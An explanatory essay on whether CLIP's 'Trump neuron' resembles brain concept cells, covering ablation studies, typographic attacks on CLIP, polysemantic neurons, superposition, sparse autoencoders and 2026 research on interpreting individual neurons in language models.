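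Rey and colleagues treat the 2006 numbers as upper bounds. Researchers choose pictures that matter to the patient, which makes responses more likely. They also tend to miss the most selective cells, which stay almost silent unless the right picture is in the set. Correcting for these biases could lower the estimate a good deal, but the biases would have to be very large to bring it from 30 down to 1.

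Researchers can run millions of images through CLIP to see what else a neuron responds to. If Goh and colleagues had tested the Trump neuron on just seven photographs of him and 80 of unrelated celebrities, landmarks and animals, it might have looked as exclusive as the Aniston cell. The Trump neuron also responds to Pence, and a concept cell may likewise respond to many related people or things that patients don't see during a session.

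Roy nevertheless defends grandmother cells, as part of a "localist" theory in which the output of a single cell has a meaning of its own. Roy counts any cell that encodes a complex idea in whatever form it appears, including cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses. Roy also cites a 2010 experiment by Cerf and colleagues, in which patients saw two pictures blended together and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. The firing of four of their cells controlled the blend, and the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials.

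The experiment shows that a few cells carry enough information to tell two known people apart, but not that each cell responds to only one person. Roy also quotes an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe have this kind of explicit meaning, but that is probably the share of responsive cells. In the 2005 data, the 51 consistent units were 39% of the units that responded and 5% of all units recorded.

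Roy's broader definition avoids part of the statistical objection. The calculation suggests that a cell responds to dozens of things, but it doesn't show whether those things are related. If they are all connected, as Aniston and Kudrow are, the cell could be said to stand for whatever connects them, and the disagreement would be largely about terminology. If many are unrelated, it is hard to say that the cell has one meaning. A hundred pictures per patient are too few to determine which is the case.

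### "Topic feature" or "concept neuron"

Goh and colleagues rejected the name "grandmother neuron" for their CLIP neurons because the neurons also respond to associated things. They were wary of "concept neuron", which neuroscientists had used for similar brain cells, because it might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. They prefer to think of the CLIP neurons as a visual version of a topic feature.

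The term comes from work on language. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A topic feature is a quantity that is high for words about one subject, such as "goal", "referee" and "stadium".

"Topic feature" describes the loose associations of CLIP's neurons better than "concept" does, and it doesn't imply that the Hitler neuron, for example, contains knowledge about who Hitler was. "Concept" may be too strong even for the brain's cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that a concept cell for Aniston works as a pointer to details stored elsewhere, and does not itself encode that she is an actress or a woman.

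### Comparing CLIP with brain scans

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) looked for a broader likeness in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*. They used functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, from five healthy people who had each viewed 50 test images 35 times. For every pair of images, they calculated how different the patterns of activity were:

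$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the pattern for image i across many voxels (small blocks of brain tissue), and r is the correlation between two patterns. They made the same comparisons using the outputs of CLIP and other networks, then checked whether the image pairs that differed most in the brain also differed most in each network.

In the hippocampus, networks trained on several kinds of input, such as images and text, matched the brain better as a group than networks trained on images alone or text alone. The difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant, perhaps because the study had few participants. The signal was also weak, and participants' patterns across the whole hippocampus did not agree with one another. The team therefore used only the 30 most active voxels, the number at which agreement peaked. This choice does not necessarily favour any network,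 but it means the result depends on a very small part of the hippocampus.

Even a stronger result of this kind couldn't show that a CLIP neuron matches a concept cell. Each voxel contains many neurons, and neighbouring cells in the hippocampus tend to respond to unrelated things, so a scan blurs together the selective responses that define concept cells. The method also compares whole patterns of activity rather than single neurons. One could mix the values of CLIP's neurons so that none of them represented a person but every distance between images stayed the same, and the match with the brain would be just as good.

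## Does one neuron stand for one person, and what has later work shown?

Goh and colleagues point out that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and that CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons. These neurons often have some connection with the person. For example, Mike Pence weakly activates the Trump neuron, which is part of how CLIP represents him.

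A test by Radford and colleagues gives an idea of how many people CLIP can recognise. They gave it 8,000 photographs of celebrities and had it pick a name for each from a list, with no training for the task. Their best model got 59.2% right with 100 names to choose from and 43.3% with 1,000. RN50-x4, the model that Goh and colleagues mostly studied, got 52.8% and 38.1%. Guessing would give 1% and 0.1%. If each of the 1,000 celebrities had equally many photographs, RN50-x4 must have named at least 380 of them correctly at least once. One neuron for each of those 380 would take up about 15% of the last convolutional layer, nearly four times the share that Goh and colleagues estimate for all geographical regions.

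### How a combination identifies someone

Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert \, \lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the list of numbers for the caption, and W is a fixed table of weights. For a given caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ gives one weight per neuron. The score is high when the neurons with large weights are the ones that fire. The formula leaves out where things are in the picture, which Goh and colleagues admit is a somewhat extreme simplification.

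Suppose that only three neurons matter: the Trump neuron, one for the US government and one for white hair. A photograph of Pence activates them at 6, 6 and 7, so $x_{\text{img}}$ has a length of √(36 + 36 + 49) = 11. Let every caption's list have a length of 1. With invented weights, the scores are:

| Caption | Trump weight | Government weight | White-hair weight | Score | Score with the Trump neuron at zero |
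|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Pence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Joe Biden | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Donald Trump | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Biden was vice-president before Pence and also has white hair, so the other two neurons do little to distinguish the two men. CLIP distinguishes them mainly by the Trump neuron, and if that neuron is at zero, the photograph matches Biden's caption best.

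Goh and colleagues give no weights for Pence, but they worked out combinations for emotions, because English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. They looked for the few neurons that best distinguished the weights for one emotion from those for the others, then cleaned up the results by hand. "Jealous" was success plus grumpy, and "bored" was relaxed plus grumpy. Small combinations also work surprisingly well for objects. A classifier that used an average of only three neurons per category included the right answer in its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

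### Does CLIP depend on the Trump neuron?

The emotion weights come from an approximation, so Goh and colleagues checked them. For each emotion, they took the neuron with the largest weight, raised its activation by hand while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the matching word went up. They don't report raising the Trump neuron's activation in this way or switching it off. Their evidence therefore shows what makes the neuron fire, but not how much CLIP relies on it to recognise Trump.

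"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports what happens when writing is added to a picture. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and "$". When "$$$" was printed over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a classifier built on CLIP mistook 36.4% of them for piggy banks. With the word "trash", it mistook 95.4% for waste containers. A few printed letters can outweigh everything else in a photograph, which makes the worry about Trump's name on podiums more serious. But printed words affect every neuron that responds to text, so these attacks don't isolate the effect of any one neuron.

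Switching a neuron off is the more direct test, but the result can be misleading. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a CLIP model that processes images with a transformer, whereas RN50-x4 uses a ResNet. Many of the transformer's neurons carry the same information, and later layers can compensate when some are removed. When the researchers replaced all the activations in one layer with their averages, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

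They then removed only what they call the second-order effect. This is the part of a neuron's contribution that passes through later attention layers, which move information between parts of the picture, and then goes straight to the output. Accuracy fell to 29.6%, because later neurons could not compensate. By this measure, each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

The Trump neuron should be easier to test. In RN50-x4, only the pooling step comes after it, so no later neurons could compensate if someone switched it off. CLIP might still recognise Trump through other neurons in the same layer.

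### Neurons with more than one subject

A neuron could matter to CLIP and still not stand for one thing. Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect lies roughly along one direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. They could therefore describe the direction r as a weighted sum of a few texts:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is the list of numbers that CLIP's language side produces for text j, and most of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. They concluded that neurons often correspond to several unrelated concepts. The texts for one neuron include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a yacht and the folds of a bullmastiff's neck. Most of these fit the idea of wealth, so one could argue that the neuron has a single subject, though the dog is hard to explain.

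The overlaps affect CLIP's answers. The team generated pictures of one thing that also contained items sharing neurons with a second thing. CLIP labelled about 23% of the dog pictures "deer", compared with 0.3% when the team chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs, such as ships and trucks, the figure was between 5% and 8%.

Goh and colleagues had suggested in 2021 how such mixtures might arise. They called some polysemantic neurons "conjoined", meaning that their subjects are superficially alike in one respect but otherwise different. For example, Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip look alike in writing. A neuron that first responded to their shared letters could later have come to respond to other things associated with the city, the country and the name. It might be left over from a stage of training when CLIP couldn't distinguish the words, or CLIP might still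 confuse them in some cases, such as large type. The team had not ruled out coincidence, and also mentioned that sharing neurons might let the model represent more concepts.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

This packing idea is called superposition. A network with two neurons can fit only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three directions 120 degrees apart, which cause little confusion if the concepts they represent rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons can fit a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Each concept then has its own pattern across many neurons, and each neuron belongs to many unrelated patterns.

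Each of the three neurons in the Pence example has a clear meaning that applies to him, so the example is not superposition. Under superposition, his pattern could involve neurons that otherwise respond to unrelated things, such as lemons and trombones. In both cases several neurons together represent a person, but only in the Pence example could a researcher identify the person by interpreting the neurons one at a time.

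If superposition is common, researchers need some way to recover the patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_k f_k\, d_k, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a direction of length 1, $f_k$ is how active that feature is (never below zero), and b is a constant. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises total feature activity. Suppose b is zero and the activations are 6, 6 and 7, as in the Pence photograph. Three features that each copy one neuron would need a total activity of 19. A single "Pence" feature in the direction (6, 6, 7)/11 needs only 11, so learning it can lower the loss if Pence appears often enough. The autoencoder would then have a Pence feature even though CLIP has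 no Pence neuron and the three neurons were already readable.

In 2024 Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for individual famous people. Such a feature is good evidence that the model has a consistent pattern of activity for the person, but that pattern may involve many units, so the feature is not evidence of a person neuron.

Evidence from vision models also suggests that individual neurons are the wrong units to study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, and finds that the neurons capture less of what the network does and are harder for people to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, likewise consider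 sparse autoencoders and similar methods a promising alternative, because single units may respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. However, AlexNet learned from category labels, and learning from captions, as CLIP did, may make a network more likely to form a unit for a subject such as Trump.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, and some of their neurons resemble CLIP's. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a model trained only on text that activate for particular image features when researchers feed the model images, and that make related words more likely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so an account of the model's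 behaviour need not involve more units if it uses the original neurons instead of those features.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further, estimating that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and he counts them separately because neurons in such models can pass on both positive and negative values. The Trump neuron in CLIP has only a positive pole because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

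Cammarata warns against taking the 90% estimate too literally, citing the Trump neuron as an example. Someone who counts its weak activations, such as those for hats and associates, will find more subjects, though mostly related ones. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what the auditor accepts as "one thing".

He also thinks that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata retrained a version of that network with later design improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things. This part of the essay bears most directly on CLIP, since RN50-x4 is also a convolutional image network. Broader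 neurons would fit the way some CLIP models seem to cover the United Kingdom with a neuron for Europe.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron in training starts responding to things related to those it already responds to. He traces the idea to the passage on conjoined neurons in the 2021 article. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone looking only at the finished neuron would see two unrelated triggers. The Philip neuron and the Trump neuron's response to hats could have formed in the same way, but confirming either would require following the neuron through CLIP's training.

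In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model had a single role or one that was overwhelmingly important, while some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text for comparison makes this a fairly easy test, which even an overly broad description could pass.

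Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellows programme, studied what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so by this standard it contributes one concept, even though it looks polysemantic from what makes it fire. The 1% figure therefore isn't a stricter version of Cammarata's estimate, because a neuron can respond to many unrelated things and still contribute only one concept at a time.

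In 2021 Goh and colleagues used the score formula to search for the text that best matched each of several emotion neurons. For the happy neuron, they found phrases about smiling. They hand-picked the published examples from a set of 28. A similar search for the Trump neuron might show whether it best matches captions that name Trump or captions about American politics in general.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. CLIP represents Pence in much the same way, which suggests that a model's representation of a person can be interpretable even without a dedicated neuron. In *Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers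 trained on labelled examples.

### How many neurons does a model need at once?

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a model might use too many at once for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues reported that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's "experts" raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Experts are groups of neurons that the model switches on selectively for each token (a word or part of a word). The model also has one expert that is always on, which they left unchanged.

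inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The result also depends on what one counts. With the always-on expert included, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%.

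This is a good objection to calling large models "clean" if "clean" means a person could trace how they reach an answer. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main function, which the study had not yet tested. It is also barely relevant to the Trump neuron, since RN50-x4 has only 2,560 neurons in that neuron's layer.

A neuron's location may matter more. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The Trump neuron has features of both. It has a ReLU, as the MLP neurons of many networks do, but its value also includes the previous block's output, so it is one channel of the ResNet's running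 total. If CLIP does compress concepts in this way, the 640 numbers it computes from this layer are a more likely place to find it, because CLIP has to distinguish the same people using a quarter as many numbers.
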